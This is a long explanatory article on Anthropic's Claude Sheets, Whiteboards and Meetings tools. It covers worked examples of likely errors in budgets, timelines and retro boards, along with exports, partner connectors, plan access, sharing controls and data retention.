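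The check recalculates the total from the salaries, months and overhead rate, then subtracts the result from the total in D6. The difference should be zero. In the faulty sheet, it would be zero at 20% overhead and −$13,750 at 25%. Conditional formatting could turn the cell red whenever it isn't zero. If the company adds a fourth hire, someone has to add that person to the check as well.

The check can't detect a wrong input. If Claude entered the support analyst's salary as $99,000 instead of $90,000, the total at 20% overhead would be $340,800 and the check would still show zero, because both calculations would use the same wrong salary. To catch the error, someone would have to compare the salaries in the sheet with the ones the company plans to pay.

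## How Claude builds and edits a whiteboard

A digital whiteboard is a large canvas where people place notes, shapes and arrows wherever they like. Teams tend to use one early in a project, before they know enough to fill in a budget or a tracker. Unlike a sheet, a board doesn't calculate anything, so its likely errors are a task under the wrong person's name, a date nobody agreed to, or a point Claude left out.

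### From a spoken plan to a timeline

People start a board the same way as a sheet, from a chat or from the template. Anthropic says that boards, like all artifacts, work only if the setting that lets Claude run code and create files is on.

The user then talks through the plan, and Claude lays it out as a timeline with owners and dates. Dynamic Business reports that people can also type or sketch their ideas, and that Claude can arrange them as diagrams, groups or flows (steps joined by arrows). Anthropic doesn't mention sketching in its launch articles. Simons (2026), in *Claude now has its own workplace tools*, describes the spoken version but, like Vonk, doesn't report trying it. It is therefore still unclear how well Claude copes with a rambling speaker.

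An invented plan shows what Claude has to work out. On Monday, December 7, a manager says, "The new pricing page has to go live on Friday the 18th. Priya can write the text this week, and Tom needs three days to build the page. Oh, and legal has to read it first."

The difficulty is the word "it", which could mean the text or the finished page.

| Task | Owner | If legal reads the text | If legal reads the finished page |
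|---|---|---|---|
| Write the text | Priya | December 7–11 | December 7–11 |
| Legal review | Nobody named | December 14–15 | December 17–18 |
| Build the page | Tom | December 16–18 | December 14–16 |
| Page goes live | Nobody named | December 18 | December 18 |

Both timelines fit the manager's words and give legal two working days. If legal reads the text before Tom starts, Priya has time to correct it. But if legal reads the finished page and asks for changes on December 18, Tom has to make them on launch day. A manager who checked only that the dates fit would miss this difference.

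The manager also didn't name anyone in legal. Claude could leave that owner blank or ask who it should be. If it fills in a name, the board will look more complete than the plan is.

When several people are in the room, Claude also has to know who is speaking. If Tom says "I'll build it", "I" means Tom. Anthropic doesn't explain in its launch articles whether Claude can tell speakers apart on a board, so it is safer to say "Tom will build the page".

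### Editing the board with colleagues

Colleagues can edit a board at the same time, by hand or by asking Claude. Priya could add a note about the old prices while Tom moves his task back a day.

Anthropic says that Sheets outlines Claude's new edits, but doesn't mention anything similar for Whiteboards. Without outlines, changes may be hard to follow, because a moved note leaves no mark where it used to be. If Claude rearranges 40 notes while a colleague is away, they could return to a board they don't recognise. Saving an image of a crowded board before asking Claude to reorganise it would at least give the team a record of the old layout.

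In Anthropic's examples, Claude mostly acts after someone asks, as when a team lays out its ideas during a meeting and then asks Claude to summarise the findings. The examples don't rule out Claude adding to a board without being asked. The spoken plan is the least clear case, since Claude might draw the timeline while the manager is talking or wait until the end. If it draws as people talk, an idea that someone mentions and then drops could stay on the board.

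### A retro with eight notes

A retro, short for retrospective, is a meeting where a team looks back at finished work and decides what to change next time. In Anthropic's example, everyone adds notes to a board, and Claude groups them by theme and drafts action items for each person.

The retro below is an illustration, not output from Claude. A team of four has just launched a website. Ana manages the team, Ben builds the site, Chloe writes the text and Dev answers customers. Each adds two notes.

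| Number | Author | Note |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ana | We found the payment bug two days before launch |
| 2 | Ana | The daily call kept us on track |
| 3 | Ben | Testing started too late |
| 4 | Ben | Most customers signed up without help |
| 5 | Chloe | I didn't know who had to approve the text |
| 6 | Chloe | Too many calls in launch week |
| 7 | Dev | Two of us answered the same customer |
| 8 | Dev | A blind customer couldn't use the sign-up page |

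Claude might sort the notes into four themes and write a one-line summary of each.

| Theme | Notes | Summary |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | 1, 3 | We started testing too late |
| Roles | 5, 7 | We weren't sure who was responsible for what |
| Calls | 2, 6 | Daily calls helped, but we had too many in launch week |
| Sign-up page | 4, 8 | Most customers signed up easily |

It might then draft these action items:

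- **Ana:** Hold fewer calls in the next launch week.
- **Ben:** Start testing two weeks before the next launch.
- **Chloe:** Decide who approves the text.
- **Dev:** Make sure only one person answers each customer.

Note 8 has disappeared from the board, though the board looks finished, with tidy themes and a task for everyone. The summary "Most customers signed up easily" is true, but it leaves out the blind customer who couldn't use the page, and nobody has been assigned to fix that problem. Claude had good reason to group notes 4 and 8, since both are about the sign-up page, but its summary reflected only the note that covered more customers.

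Chloe's action item has the wrong owner. She wrote that she didn't know who had to approve the text, and Ana, the manager, should decide that. Claude could easily make this mistake if it gives each task to the person who raised the problem. Anthropic doesn't explain how Claude chooses owners, or whether it can see who wrote each note. Claude might also have no information about the team's jobs unless someone provides it.

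Other errors are smaller. "Two weeks" doesn't appear in any of the notes, so Ben should check that he can start testing that early. The summary about calls might also combine comments about different calls. Ana was praising the daily call, but Chloe may have been complaining about calls with suppliers. If so, cutting the daily call would remove the one that worked.

The team can catch a missing point by going through the notes in order and writing an action, or "none needed", beside each. Here, Ben's task covers notes 1 and 3, Ana's covers 2 and 6, Chloe's covers 5 and Dev's covers 7. Note 4 needs no action, so only note 8 is unaccounted for.

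With 60 notes, this would take too long in a meeting. The team could ask Claude which notes have no action item, but Claude might count note 8 as covered by the summary of its theme. It is probably quicker for each person to look for their own two or three points, since Dev is most likely to notice that the blind customer was left out.

### Asking about part of the board

A user can also drag a box around part of a board and ask Claude about it. Dev could draw one around the sign-up theme and ask, "Does either of these notes need an action item?" With only two notes in the box, Claude is much less likely to overlook the blind customer than when it summarises all eight.

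The box also saves the user from describing a location in words. On a crowded board, "the notes near the top, left of the timeline" could mean several things.

Anthropic doesn't say whether Claude considers only what is in the box or the rest of the board too, which could change its answer to "Who should fix this?" If Ben's name appears beside the website tasks elsewhere on the board, Claude needs to see those tasks to suggest him. Anthropic mentions asking questions about the selected area, but not asking Claude to edit it. That may well work too, but a user should check that Claude hasn't changed anything outside the box.

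### Documents, slide decks and exports

When the team has finished, Claude can turn the board into a document or a slide deck. People can edit either one in Claude and then export it to Word or PowerPoint. How much they can change after the board leaves Claude Whiteboards depends on the format they choose.

| Result | What people can change | Where it can go next |
|---|---|---|
| Document | The text | Word, PDF, Markdown or Google Docs |
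| Slide deck | The slides | PowerPoint, PDF or Google Slides |
| PNG image | Nothing on the board separately | Anywhere that accepts a picture |
| Board in Lucid, Miro or Vani | Not specified | Depends on the product |

Correcting the board before Claude makes a document from it is safer. Anthropic doesn't mention any link between the two, so later changes to the board may not reach the document. If the team replaced Chloe with Ana on the board afterward, the document could still list deciding who approves the text as Chloe's task. Remaking a full deck would also use more of the plan's limit than a typical message, according to Anthropic's *Claude Design*.

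Only Dynamic Business reports the PNG export. Anthropic's general help for artifacts lists export formats for documents, decks, designs and animations, but not for boards. A PNG is a flat picture that works in a report or an email, but nobody can move individual notes in it.

Anthropic names Miro, Lucid and Vani as partners for continued work on the board itself. Miro is an online whiteboard. Lucid makes the whiteboard Lucidspark and the diagram program Lucidchart. Vani is a visual workspace from the Indian software company Zoho.

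Anthropic says teams can keep working on a board in these products, which suggests that at least some of it stays editable. It doesn't say whether each note arrives as a separate note, whether arrows stay attached when someone moves a box, or whether owners and dates become proper fields or plain text. The partners' statements in Anthropic's material on the Claude Design template don't settle this, because they describe designs rather than whiteboards. The presentation company Gamma promises that designs arrive "fully editable", while Miro says only that a team can refine and build on them.

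A team can test whether notes stay editable by sending a small board, such as the eight-note retro, to Miro, then trying to move note 8 by itself and change its text. If the whole board moves together, Miro has received a picture. Comments and the board's history need a separate check.

The test is more useful before a team has made many boards. Vonk warns that the easier it becomes to skip a program such as Miro, the harder it gets to leave Claude later. A team that holds a retro every two weeks would have about 26 boards after a year, and Anthropic doesn't mention a way to move them all at once.

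### Phones and large boards

Dynamic Business reports that Whiteboards is available on the web, desktop and mobile, but people may not be able to edit boards on a phone. Sheets, for example, is read-only on mobile. Anthropic says people can create and edit designs, decks and documents in the phone apps, but doesn't mention boards. Teams that plan to add retro notes from their phones may want to test this before the meeting.

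Anthropic's launch articles and general help page on artifacts don't give a maximum size for a board. Artifacts that store data, such as journals and trackers, have a default limit of 100 MB and 25,000 saved records, but Anthropic doesn't say whether this applies to boards. A retro would be far below that limit. The more practical concern is whether Claude can still group several hundred notes sensibly, and nobody has published a test of that.

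Anthropic's separate guide, *Get started with Claude Whiteboards*, is the best place to look for a size limit, an undo command or details of the transfer to Miro.

### What Miro, Lucid and others already offered

Most of what Claude does on a whiteboard isn't new. By 2025, Miro and Lucid had AI that could sort sticky notes, summarise them and draw diagrams from a typed description. Miro users could also select part of a board and have the AI turn it into a document, which is similar to dragging a box around notes in Claude.

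Other whiteboards have similar features. Canva's *Welcome to Whiteboards* teaches beginners to use "AI sorting" for their ideas, and Zoom's *Unlock visual collaboration with online whiteboards* lists categorising sticky notes as a feature. ClickUp, which makes project-management software, advertises that it can turn a description or a pasted document into an editable flowchart "in seconds", and it also has templates for retrospectives.

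Claude could already work on boards in other companies' products. *Miro*, Anthropic's directory entry for the Miro connector, describes how a user can paste a retro board's address into a chat and have Claude pull out its themes, decisions and open questions. Claude can also build a new Miro board with sticky notes, tables and diagrams. Whimsical offers a connector for creating and updating its flowcharts, mind maps and boards from a chat.

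Claude could already follow a person's changes to a drawing through the connector described in Anthropic's *tldraw*. A user can ask for a flowchart and edit it by hand, and Claude sees the changes in real time and builds on them.

Claude could also draw without any of these connectors. Anthropic's *Claude now creates interactive charts, diagrams and visualizations* introduced diagrams that appear within a reply and change as the conversation develops. These diagrams help explain what the user and Claude are discussing, while a whiteboard is for plans that a team will keep working on.

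Claude Whiteboards mainly adds convenience. A team can talk through a plan, edit the board and turn it into a deck without a Miro or Lucid account, and Claude can carry the board's context into a spreadsheet. A team that already keeps its boards in Miro gains much less, because the connector lets Claude work on them there.

Teams that move to Claude could also lose some tools for running meetings. Zoom's whiteboard has a timer and voting, and Canva's has a timer, but Anthropic mentions neither feature for Claude Whiteboards. Many teams vote in a retro to choose which problems to discuss. On a Claude board, they might have to mark the notes and count the votes by hand.

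Zoom can also import boards from Miro, but Anthropic doesn't mention importing existing boards into Claude Whiteboards. A user could ask Claude to read a Miro board through the connector and build a similar one in Claude. Claude would probably copy the text correctly, but it might not keep the notes in the same positions. That would lose information if, for example, people had put urgent tasks at the top.

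## How work passes between Claude Meetings, boards and sheets

Teams often decide during video calls what goes onto a board or into a budget. Claude Meetings brings Claude into those calls, where it can write up a plan or draw a timeline while people are still talking. Anthropic's descriptions of the feature mention documents, whiteboards and slides, but not sheets, so moving a decision from a call into a budget may take an extra step.

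### What Claude does in a call

Blake (2026) writes in *Claude Meetings Brings Live AI Help to Google Meet* that people use Meetings by connecting Google Calendar to Claude and adding Claude to a call. Claude can also join automatically, with an option to skip one-on-one calls. It appears as a participant and posts a notice in the call's chat. People can pause or remove it, and it can stay for up to eight hours.

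People can put questions to Claude aloud or in the chat, and by default it answers in writing. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Meetings, now in beta* (2026) gives the example of a team planning a customer event:

1. Someone asks Claude to start a document for the plan. Claude writes up what the team has said so far, and colleagues edit it as the discussion continues.
2. The team turns to the budget, and someone asks what last year's event cost. Claude asks for permission to look it up, posts the figure in the chat and compares it with the current plan.
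3. The team discusses timing, and someone asks for a whiteboard. The team then works on the schedule alongside the document.
4. Before the call ends, someone asks Claude to share a recap.

Afterward, the meeting has its own page in Claude with the notes, the transcript and anything Claude made. Invitees from the organisation can open the page and edit Claude's work. Blake reports that they also get an email with a link. Anthropic is working with Otter, Granola and other note-taking services so that teams can send transcripts there too.

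Claude saves a transcript, a summary and descriptions of what was on screen, but no audio. Nobody can replay Claude's record to check whether a colleague said "fifteen thousand" or "fifty thousand", so important figures are worth confirming before the call ends. If a manager shares a hiring budget on screen, its salaries could end up on the meeting page, depending on how detailed the screen descriptions are.

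Claude needs each person's permission to use their connected programs. It asks the first time, and a yes also covers later requests. For now, though, Claude asks every time someone makes a spoken request, to confirm who is speaking. This suggests that Anthropic doesn't yet trust Claude to recognise speakers reliably, so it makes sense to name each task's owner aloud in calls as well as at a whiteboard.

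### When Meetings arrived, and its limits

Like Forlini, Lacsina (2026) reported Meetings as available before its beta began on November 12, writing in *Anthropic launches AI that starts working before your meeting ends* that Claude "can now join work meetings". Levytam (2026), in *Anthropic Launches Claude Sheets and Whiteboards, Previews Meetings*, correctly called it "coming soon". That evening, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans Claude Meetings to Produce Notes and Revise Work Files* (2026) noted that Reuters and Axios had reported a beta, which conflicted with Anthropic's wording.

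TechCrunch also reported a beta on November 10. According to Slashdot's summary, *Anthropic Launches New Workplace Features To Take On Microsoft and Google* (2026), Meetings was for Team and Enterprise plans and would initially support Google Meet. Both details were right, so the reporters probably had accurate information two days before the release.

On November 12, Anthropic wrote that Meetings was "starting to roll out", so some eligible teams may have got access later. Four days later, *Anthropic launches Claude Meetings for live video calls* (Sugue, 2026) still described it as a beta that worked only with Google Meet. Anthropic plans to support other services.

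The main restriction during calls is that, by default, Claude doesn't join if the invitation includes someone from another organisation, and it leaves if such a person joins later. An administrator can change this.

Anthropic says that an administrator can allow Claude "on calls with outside guests", and Sugue reports that Claude can then stay when a guest arrives. But Owen (2026), in *What Claude Meetings means for your team's plan*, noted that TechCrunch mentioned no way to stop Claude from leaving, and warned that a team could lose Claude partway through a client call.

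On those calls, Claude posts its notice but doesn't reply in the chat. But its notes and transcript still include what the guests say. So a client's remarks would be on a page that, according to Blake, stays within the host's organisation.

Sugue lists several other conditions:

- **Turning it on:** Team members can invite Claude unless an administrator disables the feature. On Enterprise plans, an administrator has to enable it first.
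- **Excluded organisations:** The beta isn't open to customers with zero data retention (an agreement that Anthropic won't keep their data), a setup for US health-privacy rules, or their own encryption keys.
- **Cost:** Notes and transcripts are free during the beta, as are written answers that don't use a connected program. Documents, whiteboards and other work that Claude makes in a call are free through February 10, 2027.

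### Which tools work during a call

Anthropic documents the link between Meetings and Whiteboards. Claude makes a board in the event example, and Anthropic's release notes list "docs, whiteboards, and slides" as things it can build during a call. Slashdot also says Whiteboards works with Meetings, but doesn't mention a link between Meetings and Sheets.

Anthropic writes that Claude can build documents, whiteboards "or other artifacts", which could include sheets, since a sheet is an artifact. But when the team in its example discusses the budget, Claude posts last year's cost in the chat instead of starting a sheet, even though a budget would have been the obvious place to show Sheets working in a call.

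Blake wrote that Meetings "ties in with" both Sheets and Whiteboards, but described only a document and a whiteboard in a call. Blake may have mentioned Sheets only because Anthropic announced all three products together.

| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Claude builds a document or whiteboard during a call | Anthropic gives an example |
| Claude makes slides during a call | In Anthropic's release notes |
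| Claude builds or edits a sheet during a call | None, though "other artifacts" could include it |
| Claude edits an existing board during a call | None, since the example starts with a new board |
| Claude turns a board into a document or slide deck | Anthropic describes it |
| Claude uses a board's content in a sheet, then a dashboard | Anthropic says so but gives no worked example |

A team can probably still make a sheet from a call. Anthropic says people can go back to a meeting and ask Claude about it, so someone could ask for a hiring budget based on the notes. If that doesn't work, they can paste the notes into an ordinary chat and ask there. Someone who needs the budget during the call can build it in the Claude app and share their screen.

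### From a hiring plan to a dashboard

Anthropic says that once work is in Claude, an idea can move "from a whiteboard to a spreadsheet to a dashboard" without anyone repeating the details, because Claude keeps the same context. *Context* means the information Claude can draw on when it responds, such as earlier messages and the contents of a board.

Nobody has published a test of the whole path, so the steps below use the three hires from the earlier budget to illustrate what Claude would need to do. In a call about 2027, the team agrees that the support analyst will start on January 1, the engineer on March 1 and the designer on July 1. Claude then puts the dates on a whiteboard.

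| Step | What can carry over | What Claude still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Call to board | Roles and start dates | Any owners or dates that nobody mentioned |
| Board to sheet | Roles, and start dates to turn into months of work | Salaries and the overhead rate |
| Sheet to dashboard | Roles and the budget for each | Actual spending, from the company's data |

When Claude moves the roles from the board to the sheet, it has to convert each start date into months of work, which the budget formula uses. An engineer who starts on March 1 works 10 months that year, because March counts. If Claude subtracted 3 from 12, it would get 9 months, and the total would be $315,000 instead of $330,000, even if it had copied all the roles and dates correctly.

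Claude also needs salary and overhead figures, which people may not want on a shared board. It could use figures given earlier in the same chat. Otherwise, the user has to supply them or let Claude find them through a connector.

The last stage is Claude Data, which builds dashboards from a company's data. It can now also produce a written "data story" that explains the figures with charts, or a short narrated video. Anthropic says charts that use certified queries carry a "certified" badge.

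For the hiring plan, a dashboard could compare the $330,000 budget with what the company has spent. The spending would come from payroll records in a data store such as Snowflake and could update as those records change. The budget would come from the sheet, but Anthropic's examples of sources for Claude Data don't include Claude Sheets, so Claude might have to enter the $330,000 in the dashboard as a fixed number.

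### When the plan changes

Now the engineer agrees to start a month early, on February 1, and a colleague corrects the date on the board. The engineer will work 11 months, which costs $165,000 with overhead and raises the total to $345,000. If nothing updates automatically, the other two artifacts will be out of date.

| Artifact | What it shows | What it should show |
|---|---|---|
| Whiteboard | February 1 | February 1 |
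| Sheet | 10 months, $330,000 in total | 11 months, $345,000 in total |
| Dashboard | Budget of $330,000 | Budget of $345,000 |

The mismatch could cause a false alarm. Under the old plan, the company would spend $42,000 on the new hires by the end of March. With the engineer starting early, it spends $57,000. Someone in finance would see $15,000 of overspending on the dashboard, even though the team had already approved it.

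Anthropic doesn't promise that later changes to the board will carry over to the sheet, just as it doesn't for a document made from a board. Its claim about context means only that Claude can use the board when it makes the sheet. Until Anthropic documents a live link or someone demonstrates one, it is safer to treat the sheet as a copy of the plan as it stood when Claude made the sheet.

Claude could still make the update much easier. A user could write, "The engineer now starts on February 1. Update the board, the hiring budget and the dashboard." Naming all three makes Claude less likely to change only the one that is open. The user can then check that the budget shows 11 months and a total of $345,000, and that the dashboard shows the same total.

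This may be harder if different people made the artifacts. A manager might build the board in one chat, and a colleague in finance might start the budget in another. Anthropic says Claude carries context "through every step", but it's unclear from this whether the steps can happen in different people's chats. It's safer for the colleague to open the board or give Claude the dates than to assume Claude already has them.

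Meeting notes can cause a similar problem. The page for the original call will still list March 1 as the engineer's start date, which is correct as a record of the call. But if someone later asks Claude what the team decided, it could answer with the old date. Asking for the *current* start date, and where Claude found it, should make the mistake easier to spot.

A team can also reduce the number of details it has to update. If the budget includes start dates, a formula can calculate the months. With the engineer's date in E3, the formula is:

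`=13-MONTH(E3)`

MONTH returns the number of the month, so the formula gives 10 for March and 11 for February. It works if everyone starts on the first of a month in the budget year, and if Claude Sheets supports MONTH, a common spreadsheet function. Someone would still have to keep the dates in the sheet and on the board the same, but Claude would no longer have to work out the months.

### Opening other companies' apps inside Claude

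A team can avoid one of these copies by keeping its plan in the program it already uses. For example, the team can use an interactive connector to open an Asana project inside Claude. Claude then works on the original project, so colleagues who use Asana directly see the same tasks.

After connecting the program and signing in, a user can open it from Claude's navigation or ask Claude about something in it. According to Anthropic's help page, it can appear as a small card in the chat, in a panel beside the chat, or across the full screen. The user can edit the work by hand or ask Claude to do it. Claude's changes normally need the user's approval.

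In the November upgrade, some partners offered more than small views of their products. KIberblick's *Claude arbeitet jetzt direkt in Asana und Canva* (2026) reports that Notion and Confluence, two programs for shared documents, open with their full editors. The user is signed in to their own account and can see Claude's edits as it makes them.

Interactive connectors use MCP Apps, an open extension of the Model Context Protocol. With the basic protocol, a partner's server (the software that handles requests from Claude) can return information and carry out actions. With MCP Apps, the server can also supply an interface, such as a task board with buttons. Any AI product that supports the extension can display the same interface.

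Claude shows these interfaces in a sandbox, which limits what their code can reach. The partner must also list in advance any outside domains the interface will contact. Neither measure prevents Claude from making a bad edit that the user has approved.

KIberblick warns that users who have permanently allowed a connector's actions won't see a confirmation before each change. If someone has allowed Claude to update Asana tasks this way, it might rearrange a whole project without asking again. Organisations that had already approved all of a connector's tools also get the new features automatically. An administrator can turn off the interactive view and leave the ordinary connector on.

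Data protection is less clear. KIberblick found no explanation from Anthropic of how much of the conversation an embedded app can access, or how long anyone stores the data the app displays. Companies may want an answer before they open a partner's app beside a confidential chat.

Makhana Mornings' *An app inside AI chat is not the same as an agent* (2026) points out that a familiar program may also do less inside Claude than elsewhere. Anthropic doesn't support purchases through views in the chat, and the side panel and full-site views aren't available in its phone apps yet.

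When work starts in Claude, the choice of partner affects a team's chance of continuing there. Asana, monday.com and Smartsheet, three of the four partners that Anthropic names for Sheets, are on KIberblick's list of launch apps. The fourth, Airtable, isn't on that list or among the examples on Anthropic's help page, and neither are the Whiteboards partners Miro, Lucid and Vani. Both lists may be incomplete, but a team that moves a campaign tracker to Smartsheet has a better chance of continuing inside Claude than one that moves a whiteboard to Miro. The Miro team may have to open its board in Miro and use the ordinary connector when it wants Claude's help.

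## Who can use the tools, and who controls sharing

A plan can move between a call, a board and a sheet only if everyone involved can open all three. Access depends on each person's subscription and, in an organisation, on what its administrators allow.

### Plans, prices and usage limits

Anthropic sets access by plan:

| Plan | Sheets and Whiteboards (beta) | Claude Data |
|---|---|---|
| Free | Not included | Not included |
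| Pro, Max and Ultra | Included | Included |
| Team | On by default | On by default |
| Enterprise | Off until an administrator turns them on | Due to switch on by default in November 2026 |

Vonk found no mention of an extra charge for either beta tool, so users pay only for their subscription. Anthropic lists current prices on its pricing page. The reviewer who complained about Claude for Sheets in February 2026 was paying $20 a month.

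Free plan users can't create a sheet, but they may be able to work in someone else's. Anthropic's *Share artifacts* says people invited by email need a Claude account and doesn't mention a paid one.

Claude's work in a sheet counts toward usage limits, but it is unclear whose limits apply when several people share the sheet. For artifacts that call Claude themselves, such as a quiz app, Anthropic counts the usage against the person using the artifact, not its creator. If sheets follow the same rule, a colleague who asks Claude to rebuild the hiring budget uses their own allowance, not the manager's.

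Access probably doesn't differ much by region. Vonk noted that the launch material doesn't specify whether the tools reached the EU straight away, but Anthropic tends to announce regional limits where they exist. For example, its release notes list Personal Finance, released five days before Sheets, as US-only. Its table of plans for Sheets and Whiteboards lists no such limit.

Anthropic says organisations that can't join the Meetings beta, such as those with zero data retention, still use an older kind of artifact. They may therefore have to wait for Sheets and Whiteboards, whatever their plan.

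### Default settings

Team administrators have less time to prepare than Enterprise administrators, who have to turn the tools on before anyone can use them. On a Team plan the tools are on by default, so someone could put the company's salaries into a sheet before the administrator has heard of Claude Sheets.

Claude Data is the exception for Enterprise. Vonk and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Adds Shared Team Tools as Claude Data Leaves Beta* (2026) both give November 19 as the expected date for it to switch on by default, while Anthropic's help page gives November 20. It isn't certain that the change happened on either day. On November 23 the help page still read "turns on by default", but it used similar wording for an October 15 change to Docs, Slides and Design, so the present tense doesn't show whether the change had happened.

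Even if the switch went ahead, it didn't apply to Enterprise organisations where an administrator had already saved a setting. Administrators can check their current setting in the Artifacts section of the organisation settings.

Anthropic is using much the same defaults for its next release. KIberblick's *Claude Projects* (2026) reports that on December 9 Anthropic will start turning on the new Projects, which let Claude work on several tasks in parallel, for eligible Team organisations unless an administrator objects. Enterprise organisations won't get them until an administrator turns them on.

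Enterprise administrators can also restrict what Claude does through each connector, set spending limits and review activity in audit logs, according to EconoTimes.

### Sharing a sheet or board

A new sheet or board is private. Its creator can share it on the web or in the desktop app, but not from a phone:

1. Open the sheet or board and click "Share".
2. Add people. Team and Enterprise users can add colleagues directly, and Enterprise users can add whole groups. Individual subscribers invite people by email.
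3. Choose an access level for each person.
4. Under "Who has access", choose who else can open it.
5. Copy the link and send it.

Anthropic offers three access levels. The last column applies them to the hiring budget.

| Access level | What the person can do | Who might need it |
|---|---|---|
| Can view | Open it and read the comments | A team lead who wants the total |
| Commenter | Also add comments and download any files it offers | A manager who wants to question a start date |
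| Can edit | Also make changes | A colleague in finance |

These levels apply to a whole artifact, and Anthropic doesn't mention setting them for a single tab or column. The team lead who only wants the total would also see the engineer's $150,000 salary. Moving the salaries to another tab probably wouldn't hide them, but sharing a separate spreadsheet with only the totals would.

Anthropic says that moving an artifact made in Claude Code into a shared folder lets everyone with access to the folder open it and lets the folder's editors change it. The same may apply to sheets and boards, so users may want to check who can open a folder before putting a budget there.

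### Sharing outside the organisation

Anthropic writes that artifacts on Team and Enterprise plans stay inside the organisation by default. People can still share them outside the organisation in two ways, one of which is already enabled on Team plans.

| | Email invitation (beta) | "Anyone with the link" |
|---|---|---|
| Who can open the artifact | The invited person, signed in with that email address | Anyone who has the link, usually without signing in |
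| What they can do | View, comment or edit | View, but not see comments |
| Team plans | On by default | Off until an administrator allows it |
| Enterprise plans | Off by default | Off until an administrator allows it |

On a Team plan, a manager can invite an outside recruiter to edit the hiring budget without asking anyone. The recruiter can type in the cells but can't use Claude there.

The recruiter can also invite other people. Claude notifies the budget's creator, but Anthropic doesn't mention needing the creator's approval. In the October 30 version of Anthropic's *Share artifacts*, invited outsiders couldn't invite anyone, so an administrator who read the rules before Sheets launched may be wrong about who can get access. Each artifact is limited to 50 outsiders, including pending invitations.

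Withdrawing access has its own traps:

- On Pro, Max and Ultra plans, choosing "Only you" turns off the link, but people invited by email keep their access. The creator has to remove them one by one.
- On Team and Enterprise plans, the same choice removes every outsider.
- If the employee who invited a client leaves the company, the client keeps access until someone removes it.
- Turning on a public link stops outsiders who were invited by email from commenting.

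When the creator leaves, artifacts shared with the organisation stay shared. An administrator can stop the sharing or delete them.

It is less clear what record Claude keeps of changes. Anthropic describes comments and sharing notices, but no version history. The chat shows what someone asked Claude to do, but it might not show that a colleague typed a new salary into a cell. Enterprise audit logs might show an administrator who opened a sheet, but they may not record changes to individual cells.

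### Live sharing in Claude Data

A dashboard normally uses the connections of the person looking at it. If a finance manager builds one from payroll records in Snowflake and shares it with a team lead who has no access to payroll, the lead sees an error instead of the chart.

Live sharing removes the error by showing the lead results that come through the manager's connection. The lead still can't open the payroll records. Anthropic limits live sharing to people in the same organisation.

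The results alone can reveal a lot. If a chart shows that the company's only designer cost $72,000 over six months, including 20% overhead, the lead can divide by 1.2 and double the answer to get the designer's annual salary of $120,000.

Vonk warns that a data store's permissions are then "no longer the only gate". Snowflake still limits what the manager can look up, but the manager decides who sees the answer. Someone who audited only Snowflake's permissions would wrongly conclude that the team lead couldn't see any pay data.

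Sheets has no live connections, but copying a figure into a sheet creates a similar problem. If Claude looks up a salary through a connector and enters it in a cell, everyone who can open the sheet can read the salary, even if they don't have permission to see it in the original program.

### Storage, retention and training

Anthropic keeps an Enterprise customer's chats and artifacts indefinitely unless an administrator sets a limit, according to Anthropic's *Configure custom data retention controls for Enterprise plans*. The limit must be at least 30 days. For an artifact, the period restarts whenever someone opens or edits it.

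Anthropic counts a three-month limit as 90 days, so under that limit a budget last opened on January 10, 2027 would be due for deletion after April 10. Nobody could recover it once it was deleted. A company that opens its budget only twice a year could lose it between reviews.

Shortening the limit schedules all older data for deletion as soon as the administrator saves the change. The limit doesn't delete artifacts with a public link, so a forgotten public sheet could outlast the private ones.

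Only Enterprise administrators can set such a limit. On a Team plan, someone has to delete a sheet manually. Deleting the chat beside it may not be enough, since an artifact can remain after its chat is deleted. Anthropic's *Can you delete data that I sent via Team and Enterprise plans?* explains that deleting a chat removes it from the user's visible history, while separate rules apply to Anthropic's own systems.

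Under its general terms, Anthropic doesn't train its models on content from Team and Enterprise customers by default. On individual plans, it may use chats for training unless the subscriber opts out, so a freelancer should check that setting before putting a client's figures into a sheet.

Seyfferth (2026), in *Anthropic startet Claude Meetings, Sheets und Whiteboards*, an article for the German site Dr. Web, says companies in Germany, Austria and Switzerland have points to check before using the tools. They could start with retention. EU law requires companies to keep personal data no longer than they need it, and a hiring budget contains personal data once it links a salary to an identifiable person, so indefinite storage is a poor default for such a sheet. A European company would also want to know where Anthropic stores its sheets and boards, which the help pages on sharing and retention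 don't specify.

### How hard it is to leave

Vonk argues that work builds up in Claude until leaving becomes hard. A team that has used Sheets for six months has its history, comments and shared links there.

Exporting to Excel answers much of this for sheets, because a team is unlikely to depend on a spreadsheet feature that Excel lacks.

But the exported file would leave out some of the context for the numbers. The chat in which the team worked out its assumptions stays in Claude. Anthropic could include comments, since Excel files can store them, but Vonk expects the export to omit them. If a comment explains why the support analyst's cost excludes overhead, a colleague who opens the exported file may see only an odd formula.

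After a budget is exported to Excel, shared links still open the old sheet in Claude. If a colleague follows a bookmarked link and updates a salary there, the Excel version will be wrong. Reducing everyone's access to "Can view" before exporting would prevent this.

Boards are harder to take along, since it is still unclear whether their notes stay editable in Lucid, Miro or Vani.

Vonk sees MCP Apps as the "open door" in the launch, because the standard isn't limited to Claude. A team that keeps its tasks in Asana could switch to another AI product that supports MCP Apps and continue with the same project. The standard doesn't convert Claude's own artifacts into anything else, so it does little for a team whose plan exists only as a Claude sheet.

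Vonk's argument applies to most online office software, including Google Sheets, where comments and links also accumulate. Claude's tools are newer, though, and Anthropic changes its products quickly. It launched Claude Design as a separate product in April 2026 and will close that version on December 14. Users can move their projects into Claude, where the projects become artifacts. But Anthropic's *Claude Design admin guide for Team and Enterprise plans* warns that an organisation's retention limit can then permanently delete a project that nobody opens.

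Cancelling a subscription is also risky, because Anthropic doesn't explain on its help page whether a former subscriber can still edit or export existing sheets and boards. Anyone planning to cancel should export their work first.

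## What reviewers and early users said

Most early coverage of Claude Sheets and Claude Whiteboards repeats or interprets Anthropic's announcement, because journalists wrote it within hours of the launch. A few commentators published opinions over the next few days. Reports from people who have built something with the tools would be much more useful, but they are easy to confuse with reports about Anthropic's other spreadsheet products.

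### News from launch day

*Claude can now join your weekly meeting to take notes* (Moore, 2026) covered the launch for the technology site TechRadar, which labelled the article news, not a review. The headline leads with Meetings, although the Meetings beta didn't begin until two days later. The spreadsheet and whiteboard come second, as tools for "Frontier Work".

That phrase is probably Anthropic's, since Moore put it in quotation marks and the line under the headline says Anthropic wants Claude to help with "work at the frontier". In AI, *frontier* usually refers to the most advanced models. Anthropic's examples for Sheets and Whiteboards are more ordinary: a campaign tracker, a hiring budget and a retrospective.

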